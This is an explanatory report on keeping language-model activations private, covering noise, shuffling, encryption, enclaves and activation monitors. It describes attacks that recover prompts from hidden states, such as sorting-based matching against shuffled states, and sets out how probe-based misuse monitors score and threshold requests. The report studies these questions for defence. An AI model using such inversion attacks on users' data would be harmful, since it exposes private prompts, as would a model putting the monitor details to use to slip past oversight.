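A company that has to send or store activations can change them first so that they reveal less. The changed activations must still be useful to their recipient, usually the rest of the model. Random noise is the simplest change, but it hides information from the model as well as from an observer. Scrambling is meant to avoid this problem by changing the activations in ways that the intended recipient can undo or work around.

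### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a number on the protection that noise gives. A randomized procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

To protect a single prompt, the guarantee has to hold for any two prompts x and x′ the user might have sent. This is much stricter, because two prompts can differ in every word. If both are equally likely, an observer who sees the output can pick the right one at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.995% for ε = 10.

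One way to meet the definition is to add Laplace noise to every number in the activation. The noise has scale b, and larger values of b spread it more widely:

b = Δ/ε, where Δ = max ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖₁

The sensitivity Δ is the largest total difference between the activations of any two prompts.

Suppose an activation is a single number, 1 for "Anna has lupus" and 0 for "Anna has asthma", and these are the only possible prompts. Then Δ = 1. With ε = 1, an observer who guesses lupus whenever the noisy number is above 0.5 is right about 70% of the time (1 − ½e^(−0.5)). With ε = 0.1, this falls to 52%, so the diagnosis is well hidden. But the rest of the model also receives only the noisy number, so if it has to name a suitable drug, it will choose one for the wrong disease nearly half the time.

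Real activations need far more noise, because Δ must be as large as the difference between the two most different prompts, even if the two that matter are close together. If the number can range from −200 to 200 across all prompts, then Δ = 400. At ε = 1, the observer and the model would each guess correctly between lupus and asthma only 50.06% of the time. Differences also add up across the vector, so for 4,096 such numbers Δ is about 1.6 million.

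### How noise performed in tests

Dong and colleagues tested several ways of changing the states from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using long mental-health questions and their trained decoder. They measured the model's usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gets about 25%.

| Change | MMLU | Text recovered by the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | Token F1 of 88.8 |
| Model quantized to 8 bits | 65% | Token F1 of 88.8 |
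| Model quantized to 4 bits | 62% | Token F1 of 88.6 |
| Dropout: 70% or more of each state set to zero | About 25% | Semantic similarity still above 70 out of 100 |
| Noise on input embeddings, standard deviation 0.01 | Below 40% | Almost as good as without noise |
| Noise on input embeddings, standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1 | About 25% | Little |

No setting both stopped the decoder and kept the model useful. The dropout result is the hardest to interpret because two unrelated questions about mental health may already be fairly similar.

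Dong and colleagues also added Laplace noise to the states after limiting the numbers to a fixed range. With a range of −200 to 200 and ε = 5,000, the model lost a little accuracy and the decoder worked as well as before. As they lowered ε, the model became almost useless before the decoder stopped recovering similar text. An ε of 5,000 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, because the bound it sets, e^5,000, has more than 2,000 digits. The true ε is probably even higher. They used a sensitivity of 400, which is right for one number. If they limited each number separately, as their description suggests, ε for a whole state is 4,096 times larger, or about 20 million.

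Even at the mildest setting, Laplace noise stopped Token Basis Selection, the paper's optimization attack for deep layers. The paper suggests that removing some of the noise first might make the attack work again. It doesn't mention retraining the decoder on noisy states, which an attacker who knew about the noise could easily do.

Token-by-token search can still recover prompts when noise has badly degraded the model's output. When Thomas and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input embeddings of Gemma-2-2B, its score on LiveBench, a broad test of language, reasoning and mathematics, fell to 5.8% of normal. Their search still recovered the prompts with a Rouge-L score of 91 out of 100. The search works as long as the right token's state is closer to the observed one than any other candidate's, and it can often tolerate more error than the half-gap condition guarantees.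 The model has a harder task, because it must write a correct answer using the noisy states.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 didn't measurably reduce Gemma's performance, but it lowered Llama-3's MMLU score by more than a third. The two models were given different tests, but their embeddings also differ in size, so a noise level that is harmless to one model may badly degrade another.

### Choosing the noise for sentence embeddings

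A sentence embedding often has an easier job than a hidden state. If a company only needs to sort messages by topic, the embedding can lose most of the wording. Tang, Jiang and Niu (2025), in *TextCrafter*, train a small network to choose the noise for each embedding. The network gets a higher reward when the protected embedding stays close to the original, when it is close to the centre of a group of embeddings, and when a classifier finds no sign of personal information in it. The network also picks a direction v to leave untouched. If δ is the noise it proposes, TextCrafter adds

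δ′ = r × (δ − (δ · v)v) / ‖δ − (δ · v)v‖

where r sets the length of the change.

| Texts | Recovered exactly, unprotected | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, ordinary Gaussian noise | Accuracy, TextCrafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 68% | 95.5% | 65% | 76% |
| Drug side effects | 84% | 98% | 63% | 75% |
| Film reviews | 83% | 98.5% | 73% | 79% |
| General news | 32% | 86% | 63.5% | 74.5% |

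Both kinds of noise reduced exact recovery by vec2text to almost zero. TextCrafter preserved more accuracy, but it was still 11 to 23 percentage points lower than without protection. With TextCrafter, the classifier's 75% accuracy on drug side effects may come mostly from choosing the more common answer, since its macro-F1 score, which gives each class equal weight, was only 51.

The untouched direction probably contributes little to the better accuracy. These embeddings have 768 dimensions, so removing one direction from random noise hardly changes the noise. Pulling embeddings towards the centre of a group more likely explains the improvement, since it would remove details of individual sentences and keep the general subject.

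Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't use TextCrafter's protection network. They criticize Gaussian noise because attackers who adapt to it can filter it out, but they don't test TextCrafter against attackers who adapt to it. An attacker who could submit texts and receive their protected embeddings could train vec2text on those pairs, so the near-zero recovery rates apply only to attackers without that access.

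### The no-free-lunch theorem

*No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) proves that a user who randomizes prompts to protect them has to trade privacy against usefulness. A simple case shows why. Suppose a user is equally likely to send either of two prompts, and they need different answers. The server works from the protected version and gives the wrong answer with probability u. Anyone at the server can look at the answer and guess the prompt it fits, and will be right with probability 1 − u. If p is how far the best observer's success rate exceeds 50%, then

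p + u ≥ ½

Perfect privacy means p = 0, so u is at least ½ and the answer is no better than a coin flip.

This argument assumes that the two prompts need different answers. If the task is only to identify the language of a message, the server can do it perfectly without learning whether the message mentions lupus or asthma. The argument also assumes that the server can read the answer. If only the user can unscramble the answer, the server can produce a correct one without learning anything from it. Encryption and the scrambling schemes both rely on this exception.

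### Why shuffled activations still work

A layer spends most of its time multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results, and the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. The activation (0.6, 0.8) with weights (3, −1) gives 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. Swapping the numbers in both gives (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 3), and −0.8 + 1.8 is also 1. In general, if π is a matrix that shuffles the numbers in a vector,

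(hπ)(πᵀW) = hW

because πᵀ puts them back in order. Many other steps don't depend on the order either. Layer normalization, for example, uses averages over the whole vector.

Three schemes use this fact. In STIP, the model's developer shuffles the weights, gives them to the server and tells only the user how to shuffle the input and unshuffle the output. Centaur also uses shuffled weights, but it protects most of the attention calculation by splitting the numbers into random-looking shares, so that neither the developer nor the server alone can read the numbers. Some steps are slow to compute on shares, so the developer sees shuffled states at those steps. PermLLM also reveals shuffled states at the slow steps. At two of them, it shuffles the numbers within each token's row, using a different order for each row, and then shuffles the rows.

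All three schemes were proposed with the argument that nobody could try every order. A vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,096! possible orders, a number with about 13,000 digits. KV-Cloak's security argument relied partly on a similar count.

### Matching without the right order

Thomas and colleagues broke all three schemes without finding any of the permutations. Their search works as before, except that it sorts the entries of both vectors before comparing them. Suppose the state for "lupus" is (0.6, 0.8, −0.3) and the server receives (0.8, −0.3, 0.6). Sorting either one gives (−0.3, 0.6, 0.8), so the total difference is zero. If the state for "asthma" is (0.9, 0.1, −0.2), it sorts to (−0.2, 0.1, 0.9), which differs from the sorted observed state by 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the attacker accepts "lupus".

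Shuffling the rows only forces the attacker to make more comparisons. The first token's state depends on no other token, so the attacker runs each candidate token through the model by itself and compares the result with every row. After finding a match, the attacker sets that row aside and searches the remaining rows for the second token's state.

With both kinds of shuffling, the search recovered at least 99.0% of prompts exactly from every layer tested in Gemma-2-2B, and at least 97.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. STIP and Centaur also hide the input embeddings from the server. But in many models, the matrix that scores output tokens contains the same numbers, and the server has a shuffled copy of it. For other models, the server could collect embeddings from the requests it receives.

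A second argument for the security of STIP and Centaur used distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of data depend on each other. The expected distance correlation with the input was no higher for shuffled states than for states reduced to one random number, and the designers assumed that nobody could reverse such a reduction. Thomas and colleagues showed that this assumption is doubtful and that a low distance correlation doesn't rule out accurate recovery. The argument also covers only one token at a time, but the attack works because each token's state depends on the tokens before it.

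Thomas and colleagues then tried combining shuffling with other changes to Gemma-2-2B. The Rouge-L scores are for the layer where recovery worked best:

| Change to the model or prompt | Rouge-L, not shuffled | Rouge-L, rows and numbers shuffled | LiveBench score, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 93 | 7 | 101.4% |
| A random vector before the prompt | 93 | 19 | 102.9% |
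| 8-bit quantization | 89 | 73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit quantization | 88 | 71 | 92.2% |

Light noise and shuffling together protected the prompts well, although neither did so alone. The two LiveBench scores above 100% are within the test's normal variation. Thomas and colleagues tuned their matching threshold for each setting but always compared states in the same way. They warn that a better attack might succeed. They propose their own defence, Cascade, which divides a prompt's tokens among several machines.

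### Scrambling the model along with the prompt

In *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme called AloePri. A customer who has the weights of an open model makes a secret list that replaces every token in the vocabulary with another, so "lupus" might become "teapot". The customer then changes the weights so that the model treats "teapot" as it used to treat "lupus", and uploads the changed model to a cloud server. The server receives scrambled prompts and returns scrambled answers, which the customer translates back.

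If the customer only reordered the embeddings, the server could find the order by comparing them with the public model's. AloePri therefore adds noise to the embeddings, by default with the same standard deviation as the embeddings themselves. It also multiplies the weights by secret matrices P and Q that cancel out:

(hP)(QW) = hW, because PQ = I

The protected models still work almost normally. MMLU scores fell from 81.95% to 80.61% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 91.72% to 90.67% for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Losses were larger on some tests. For example, one Qwen3 model fell from 89.55% to 82.21% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Preparing the DeepSeek model took about eight hours, but its answers afterwards were only slightly slower.

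Lin and colleagues tested AloePri against seven existing attacks, assuming that the attacker knows how it works. Dong and colleagues' internal-state attack recovered nothing from the full scheme, but with only the noise in place, it recovered 40% of tokens from hidden states and 87% from attention scores. A version of Thomas and colleagues' matching attack was the most successful against the full scheme, recovering 13.5% of tokens from Qwen2.5-14B and 25% from Qwen3-14B. It found less than 3% of names, addresses and other personal details in any model, so most of what it recovered may have been common words.

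AloePri's most obvious weakness is that it uses the same replacement list for every prompt. This makes it a substitution cipher, so common tokens stay common after replacement. When the attacker had other text from the same medical collection, matching tokens by frequency put the right one among the top 100 candidates only 16.5% of the time, so frequency matching alone may not expose much. But an attacker who learned the true text of one prompt would know the replacement for every token in it, and could read those tokens in all the customer's other prompts. Many companies begin each request with the same instructions, which sometimes leak and would give an attacker some of this known text. Lin and colleagues don't report testing this attack.

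They also prove a privacy guarantee based on a variant of differential privacy, but it adds almost nothing in practice. Its ε limits how much swapping two tokens can change what the server receives. If the customer doesn't also randomize the prompt, their formula gives an ε of at least π²n(n − 1) for a vocabulary of n tokens at the default noise level. With 150,000 tokens, that is more than 200 billion. The scheme's security therefore depends on whether anyone finds a better attack, and they aim only to stop "constrained attackers".

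### Training the model to send less

In some split systems, the user's computer runs both the first and the last few layers and the server runs the middle, so the server receives neither the prompt nor the answer. In *From Prompts to Responses*, Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) showed that the server can still recover both, even if the user has privately fine-tuned the model.

The PIDI attack relies on fine-tuning changing the model's first and last layers little. The server estimates the answer by running the middle layers' output through the original model's last layers, and estimates the prompt with a decoder trained on as few as 50 examples. It then improves both estimates by adjusting input vectors until the original model's first layers produce states close to the observed ones. It adjusts 50 positions at a time and then all of them together, which works better on long texts than adjusting them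 all together from the start.

ADMI, the defence Gu and colleagues propose, trains the user's layers to make this harder. Before a state leaves the user's computer, a small network turns it into averages μ and standard deviations σ, and draws random numbers from them. Training adds the penalty

½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

which is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1. In that case the server would receive the same kind of random noise for every prompt, so the penalty discourages the network from sending anything the task doesn't need. A second penalty pushes the last layers away from the original model's, to make the answer harder to estimate. An extra component, the adapter, carries the unprotected state directly from the user's first layers to the last ones.

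The attack scores below are averages for prompts and answers on BLEU, which measures shared short word sequences from 0 to 1. MID is an earlier defence that also penalizes unnecessary information, and DP-Forward adds noise:

| Model and questions | No defence | DP-Forward | MID | ADMI | Task score, no defence | Task score, ADMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, finance | 0.868 | 0.721 | 0.167 | 0.017 | 0.560 | 0.516 |
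| Qwen2.5-7B, finance | 0.892 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.004 | 0.550 | 0.527 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general | 0.876 | 0.321 | 0.062 | 0.011 | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 0.985 | 0.727 | 0.139 | 0.270 | 0.183 | 0.163 |

ADMI usually gave the best protection, but on general questions with Qwen2.5-7B it leaked more and scored lower on the task than MID. With Llama-3.2-3B, it lowered the task score on general questions by about 30%.

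The adapter helps explain how ADMI can protect prompts so well with a fairly small loss in performance, because it lets information bypass the server. The comparison doesn't include a version without the server's layers, so it doesn't show how much they still contribute to the answers.

The attacker in these tests has the original first and last layers but not the protected ones. An attacker who knew about ADMI could train a similar system on public text, then train a decoder on the states that system sends. Decoders sometimes work on related models, so this would be a more demanding test than PIDI.

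### Keeping less

A company can also store only part of the activations. Storing only those from the last position prevents token-by-token search, but an attacker can still test whole sentences if most of the wording is predictable.

Reducing the number of dimensions gives limited protection, because an attacker who knows the reduction can apply it to every candidate token. Sixteen numbers of 16 bits each can hold 256 bits, while identifying one of 128,000 tokens takes about 17. Thomas and colleagues considered reducing a state of 4,096 numbers to a single random weighted sum. They calculated that two states whose numbers differ by a total of D have at least a 32% chance of giving sums that differ by D/64 or more. One sum would rarely identify the token, but several together might. The reduction would probably hinder a decoder that has to learn from examples more than it would hinder a search.

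Another option is to remove one concept. If w is a direction of length 1 that separates health questions from other prompts, a company can store

h′ = h − (w · h)w

Removing the direction w = (1, 0) changes the state for "lupus" from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), which leaves no signal for a probe that reads only that direction. If the state for "asthma" was (0.5, 0.3), it becomes (0, 0.3), and the two are still easy to tell apart. Removing a concept can therefore stop a particular probe and still leave enough information for someone with the model's weights to recover the diagnosis.

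Storing only probe scores removes much more, but an attacker can still use detailed scores to confirm a guess. A 16-bit score has 65,536 possible values. If an attacker computes the score for a million candidate sentences and the scores are evenly spread, about 15 will match the stored one. Three independent scores would usually leave only the right sentence. If the company keeps only a yes or no from a probe that flags 1% of prompts, a flag narrows the million candidates only to about 10,000. That hides the wording well, but if the probe detects questions about illness, the flag still reveals that the user asked one.

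## Protecting activations with encryption and secure hardware

Cryptography can let a server run a model on activations that it can't read. Homomorphic encryption computes on encrypted numbers, and secure multi-party computation splits every number among several servers. Both are still far too slow for an ordinary chatbot. Trusted execution environments are much faster, and companies already use them, but their users have to trust the chip makers and whoever can physically reach the machines.

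### Computing on encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts the prompt's input embeddings and sends them to the server. The server runs the model on the encrypted embeddings and returns an encrypted result, which only the user can decrypt.

Many recent systems use a scheme called CKKS. In a toy version, all arithmetic is modulo 1,000, so only the last three digits count, and the user's secret key is 7. To encrypt a message m, the user picks a random number a and a small error e, and sends the pair

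(a, b), where b = −7a + m + e

To decrypt a pair, the user computes 7a + b, which gives m + e.

Multiplying the activation (0.6, 0.8) by 100 gives the whole numbers 60 and 80. With a = 123 and e = 1, 60 encrypts to (123, 200). With a = 456 and e = −1, 80 encrypts to (456, 887). To apply the weights (3, −1), the server multiplies the first pair by 3 and subtracts the second, which gives (913, 713) modulo 1,000. The user computes 7 × 913 + 713 = 7,104, keeps the last three digits, 104, and divides by 100 to get 1.04. The exact answer is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. The server didn't need the key, but the error grew from 1 to 4.

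Anyone could guess a key of 7, so real systems use much larger numbers. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients and a modulus of 1,763 bits. In the full scheme, each multiplication uses up part of the modulus. When little is left, the server has to refresh the encrypted number, a step called bootstrapping. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes bootstrapping as the part of CKKS that takes the most computation.

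### Why nonlinear steps cost so much

CKKS can only add and multiply. That suits the linear parts of a model, which multiply activations by weights and add up the results. But softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, also needs exponentials and a division.

To find 1/s, the server can start with a guess y and repeatedly replace it with y(2 − sy). If s = 4 and the first guess is 0.1, the next four values are 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. Each round takes two multiplications, one after the other. The server can't see s, so it can't adjust its first guess to suit it. If s were 40, starting from 0.1 would give −0.2 and then −2, moving away from the correct answer of 0.025. The server therefore has to start with a guess small enough for the largest possible s, then run enough rounds to be accurate for the smallest.

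The server also replaces exponentials with polynomials, and a wider range of inputs requires a polynomial of higher degree. In language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest, which widens this range. Park and colleagues reduce these outliers by adding fixed tokens before the prompt and by rotating the activations, which spreads a large value over many dimensions.

Another scheme, TFHE, can look up a function's value in a table without decrypting the input, but it handles only one number at a time. Softmax over 1,024 scores needs 1,024 exponentials and one division. Yu and colleagues measured 44.1 seconds for this softmax with CKKS alone and 57.9 seconds with TFHE alone. Using CKKS for the exponentials and TFHE for the division took 22.2 seconds.

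The share of time spent on nonlinear steps varies by system. They took more than 70% of the time per output token in the system that Yu and colleagues improved on. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) uses TFHE for all nonlinear steps, which account for 971 of an estimated 986 seconds for one block of GPT-2. But *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that linear work took 5.65 of the 11.12 seconds in a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, and bootstrapping took another 2.30 seconds. Matrix multiplications take a larger share of the time in this system because it processes 128 tokens together and uses very efficient polynomials.

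### What encrypted inference costs now

Even small models are slow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOAI*, report 2.36 minutes per input, averaged over a batch, and Fan and colleagues list the model as BERT-base, which has only about 110 million parameters. The larger models in recent tests have 7 or 8 billion:

| System | Model and input | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 4,096 tokens, only the last 128 encrypted | 8 RTX 4090 processors | 85 seconds for the prompt, 33 seconds per output token |
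| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366 seconds for the prompt |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one output token after 512 to about 8,000 tokens | 1 A100 | 5.2 to 6.8 minutes, estimated from timings of the parts |

A 100-token answer would take about 56 minutes at the speed Park and colleagues report. Their method also requires the user to put everything private at the end of the prompt, because the server sees the rest.

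The approximations seem to do little harm to the model. Yu and colleagues' method raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 1.6% on average, compared with 30% for an earlier method that used less precise tables. Fan and colleagues report that their polynomials raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79, but they have not yet reported the perplexity of the encrypted computation. On one test prompt, all three encrypted runs produced the expected next token.

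### Splitting numbers between servers

Secure multi-party computation can do the same calculation without encryption. Suppose two servers work modulo 100, and the user writes the activation (0.6, 0.8) as 6 and 8. The user splits 6 into 71 and 35, which add up to 106, or 6 modulo 100, and splits 8 into 52 and 56. Server A receives 71 and 52, and server B receives 35 and 56. The user chose A's numbers at random, and B's look just as random to anyone who doesn't have A's, so neither server learns anything about the activation from its own share.

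Each server applies the weights (3, −1) to what it has:

A: 3 × 71 − 52 = 161, or 61 modulo 100

B: 3 × 35 − 56 = 49

The user adds the two results, gets 110, keeps 10, and reads it as 1.0. The servers didn't have to communicate.

They do have to communicate to multiply two secret numbers, as attention does with queries and keys. Suppose they hold shares of x = 6 and y = 8, and also shares of random numbers prepared in advance, a = 2 and b = 5, and of their product, c = 10. They reveal only the differences d = x − a = 4 and f = y − b = 3, which say nothing about x and y because a and b are random. Then

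xy = c + d·b + f·a + d·f = 10 + 20 + 6 + 12 = 48

and each server can compute its share of this sum. One exchange of messages is enough for a whole matrix multiplication.

Nonlinear steps take many exchanges between the servers. A server holding 71 can't determine whether the shared number is larger than 10, because that depends on the other share. To compare two numbers, the servers have to run a longer protocol, and a softmax needs many such steps. According to *CryptoGen* (2026), some systems combine the two kinds of cryptography because homomorphic encryption is better for large matrix multiplications, while multi-party protocols can do comparisons and exponentials more accurately and fairly efficiently.

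Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems and projected what some of them would cost with larger models:

| Method and system | Time per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Data sent per token | Projected time, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers and a trusted dealer (SIGMA) | 23 to 38 seconds, without preparation | 12 to 19 GB | 115 seconds |
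| Three servers (PUMA) | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | 27 minutes |
| Two parties, combined with homomorphic encryption (BumbleBee) | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption alone (NEXUS), one query | 28 minutes | Not listed | 4 hours |

SIGMA looks fastest partly because its figures leave out the keys that the dealer must deliver for every query. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the keys would total about 1.4 TB and take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. An unprotected model of this size produces a token in tens of milliseconds.

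The rows are only roughly comparable. Of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems, Das and colleagues found only one whose published results they could compare directly. They also found that the largest ordinary model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024.

Most of these systems assume that every party follows the protocol, and those with several servers also assume that the servers don't combine their data. If servers A and B did, they could recover the activation by adding their shares. Cryptography may also leave other information visible, often including the length of the prompt.

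### Giving each machine only some of the tokens

Thomas and colleagues broke the permutation schemes by searching for one token at a time, which requires a hidden state at nearly every position. Their own scheme, Cascade, therefore gives each machine the states for only some positions. For example, when a ten-token prompt is divided among three machines in groups of two tokens, the first machine gets the states for tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8, the second gets those for 3, 4, 9 and 10, and the third gets those for 5 and 6.

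Each machine can process its own tokens alone, except during attention. For that step, Cascade adds machines that each receive the queries from one group of tokens and the keys and values from another, and return a partial result with a weight. For example, partial results of 4 and 8 with weights of 1 and 3 combine to give (1 × 4 + 3 × 8)/4 = 7. The combined result is exactly what ordinary attention would give, so the model's answers don't change.

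To reach token 7, the first machine has to guess all the tokens in between at once. Thomas and colleagues calculate that this could take up to 256,000⁵, or about 10²⁷, runs of Gemma-2-2B. This overstates the protection, because the machine receives the embeddings of tokens 7 and 8 directly, which leaves only four tokens unknown, and an attacker would try likely tokens first. If the right token were among the top 100 candidates at each position, finding all four would take at most 100 million runs. Larger gaps are much safer, and with eight machines and groups of eight tokens, each gap is 56 tokens long.

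Thomas and colleagues also tested Cascade against models trained to fill in the missing text. The scores are Rouge-L, from 0 to 100:

| What the attacker has | Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the tokens themselves | 8 or more machines, groups of 8 or more | Below 10 |
| States after the first layer | 4 machines, single tokens | 70 |
| States after the first layer | 8 machines, groups of 8 | 22 |
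| States after the first layer | 12 machines, groups of 8 | 19 |

The machines that compute attention have access to two groups at once, so Cascade divides their groups further. With a four-way division, the score for these machines was 24.

These averages don't show that, with groups of eight, the first machine receives the first eight tokens of the prompt in readable form. "Anna has lupus and takes" is five tokens long, so that machine would learn both the name and the diagnosis without any attack. Smaller groups avoid this but make the missing text easier to fill in.

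Cascade also depends on the machines not sharing their data. In *Cascade*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) assume that every party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives, and they analyze each machine's share "in isolation". If the machines pooled their states, they could recover the prompt with the ordinary search. A company running several of them would have the same advantage. In the speed test with eight main machines, the full design also called for 64 attention machines, but the test used only 18 computers, so some presumably did the work of several machines.

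Secret sharing is also vulnerable to collusion, but a single share is random and reveals nothing, whatever method an attacker tries. A machine in Cascade holds real hidden states. The attacks tested mostly failed, but a better one might succeed. Cascade is far faster, though. With eight main machines, it ran BERT-base on a 128-token prompt in 0.74 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for PUMA and 0.09 without protection. It ran Llama-2-7B in 12.7 seconds, but with only two main machines, which gives much weaker privacy.

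### Hardware that keeps its operator out

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, lets a processor work on unencrypted numbers while hiding them from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks other programs, including the operating system, from reading it. Enclaves need much less computation than cryptographic methods because they can run a softmax directly instead of replacing it with polynomials.

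The user still has to know which program is running inside. Remote attestation works roughly like this:

1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads.
2. It signs the hash, together with a public key for the enclave, using a key that the chip's maker has certified.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs.
4. If both are right, the device encrypts the prompt so that only that enclave can read it.

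The largest announced service of this kind is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple launched it on its own chips in 2024 and announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* in June 2026 that it would also run on Google Cloud. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Intel's TDX technology isolates the virtual machines there, NVIDIA's Blackwell graphics processors protect data while the model runs, and Google's Titan chip checks that each machine starts up correctly.

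Apple promises that the service keeps no data after a request, that administrators have no special access while it runs, and that nobody can single out a particular user's requests. Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved, and Apple says it will publish all of that software for outside researchers to inspect. The protections on Google Cloud were due to be phased in over summer 2026. Apple (2026) publishes an audit report on the system that sets up Private Cloud Compute machines, but the report covers the year to April 2026, before the announcement. Neither Apple's nor Google's announcement gives figures for the cost or the slowdown.

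A different design keeps only part of the model inside the enclave. Talaria, described in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), runs attention and other weight-free steps in the enclave and sends the large matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor. The enclave first adds a random mask to each activation it sends. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8), the weights are (3, −1), and the mask is 10 × (2, 5). The graphics processor receives (20.6, 50.8) and returns 11. An earlier calculation showed that the weights turn (2, 5) into 1, so the enclave subtracts 10 × 1 and gets the right answer, 1.

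Talaria reduced the share of tokens that existing attacks recovered from over 97.5% to 1.34%. But its equations appear to leave a gap, because the operator knows the vector (2, 5) and only the multiplier 10 is secret. The operator can multiply the masked activation by (5, −2), a direction in which the mask has no effect:

5 × 20.6 − 2 × 50.8 = 1.4 = 5 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8

This reveals one exact fact about the activation. In a real model, the operator could learn many such facts about each activation and use them to test candidate tokens. Unless the attacks in the paper used such facts, the 1.34% figure doesn't show how well Talaria would resist an attack that does.

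### Attacks on the hardware itself

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each places an inexpensive device between a processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail can recognize repeated values because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address identically. Both attacks recovered keys used for attestation. With such a key, an operator could run a program that copies every activation while sending users' devices false proof that an approved program is running in an enclave. TEE.fail worked against Intel's TDX, among other products.

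Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attacks of this kind. Huang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their analysis. Users therefore have to rely on locks, cameras and staff checks at a data centre owned by the operator the enclave is supposed to keep out.

Apple's design includes some protection against a stolen key. Apple keeps a public, append-only record of the Google Cloud machines in the service, and for components that could leak user data, it requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. An attacker would presumably have to defeat each vendor's attestation and use a machine in the record. This makes the attack harder, but Apple doesn't claim in its announcement that the attack is impossible.

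### When an approved program releases information

These methods protect activations only during the computation. Suppose an enclave runs a chatbot and a verbalizer, and the approved program writes "the user has lupus" to the provider's log. Attestation proves that the approved program wrote the entry, but the entry is ordinary text that the provider's staff can read, copy or lose. If the program released the hidden states instead, anyone with the model's weights could recover the prompt.

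Cryptographic methods have the same limit. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes a safety check against jailbreaks that runs during encrypted inference. With ordinary homomorphic encryption, only the user can decrypt the result of such a check, so a provider that wants to act on it needs the user or another party to reveal it. As with stored probe scores, a yes-or-no result reveals much less than several detailed numbers.

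## Activation monitoring and what its logs retain

Encryption and enclaves can hide activations while a model runs, but a provider that monitors for misuse has to release some result from that protection. Google and Anthropic both use probes to monitor live traffic. Probes need almost no stored data, so the risk to users depends mostly on what else the provider keeps.

### One request through a monitor

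Suppose someone at a clinic pastes 1,000 tokens of a patient database into a chatbot and asks how a hacker might have got in. One row reads "Anna Lindqvist, lupus". The question is harmless but resembles one an attacker might ask, and the provider runs a probe to detect hacking.

The model computes its hidden states, which it needs anyway to answer, and the probe turns them into a score for each token. Even a probe that reads every layer doesn't have to hold all the layers at once, because its score is a sum with one term per layer:

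z = w₁ · h₁ + w₂ · h₂ + … + b

The program can add each term as that layer finishes, and then let the next layer overwrite the states.

One high score could be a fluke, so monitors combine the scores of neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's monitor keeps a running average,

s_t = αz_t + (1 − α)s_{t−1}

where z_t is the score at token t and α is the weight of the newest score. With α = 1/2 and a starting value of 0, scores of 0, 4 and 2 give averages of 0, 2 and 2. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, chose this method because the program has to store only one number between tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, selected a probe that calculates ten weighted averages over each stretch of ten tokens, which takes about 200 stored numbers.

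The monitor then compares the result with a threshold. In Anthropic's system, an exchange above the threshold goes to a second model, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained to spot dangerous content, which reads the text. The final score combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives the clinic's request a 2 and the second model gives it −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a cut-off at zero, the clinic would get its answer. Kramár and colleagues instead use two thresholds. Their monitor allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model for a decision.

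| Step | Data that exists | Who can read it | Must the provider store it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs | One vector per token per layer | The serving software and whoever controls the machine | No |
| Probe runs | One score per token | The same | No |
| Comparison with threshold | A combined score and a decision | The same, and the monitoring team if the system logs it | Only to adjust the threshold or notice repeated behaviour |
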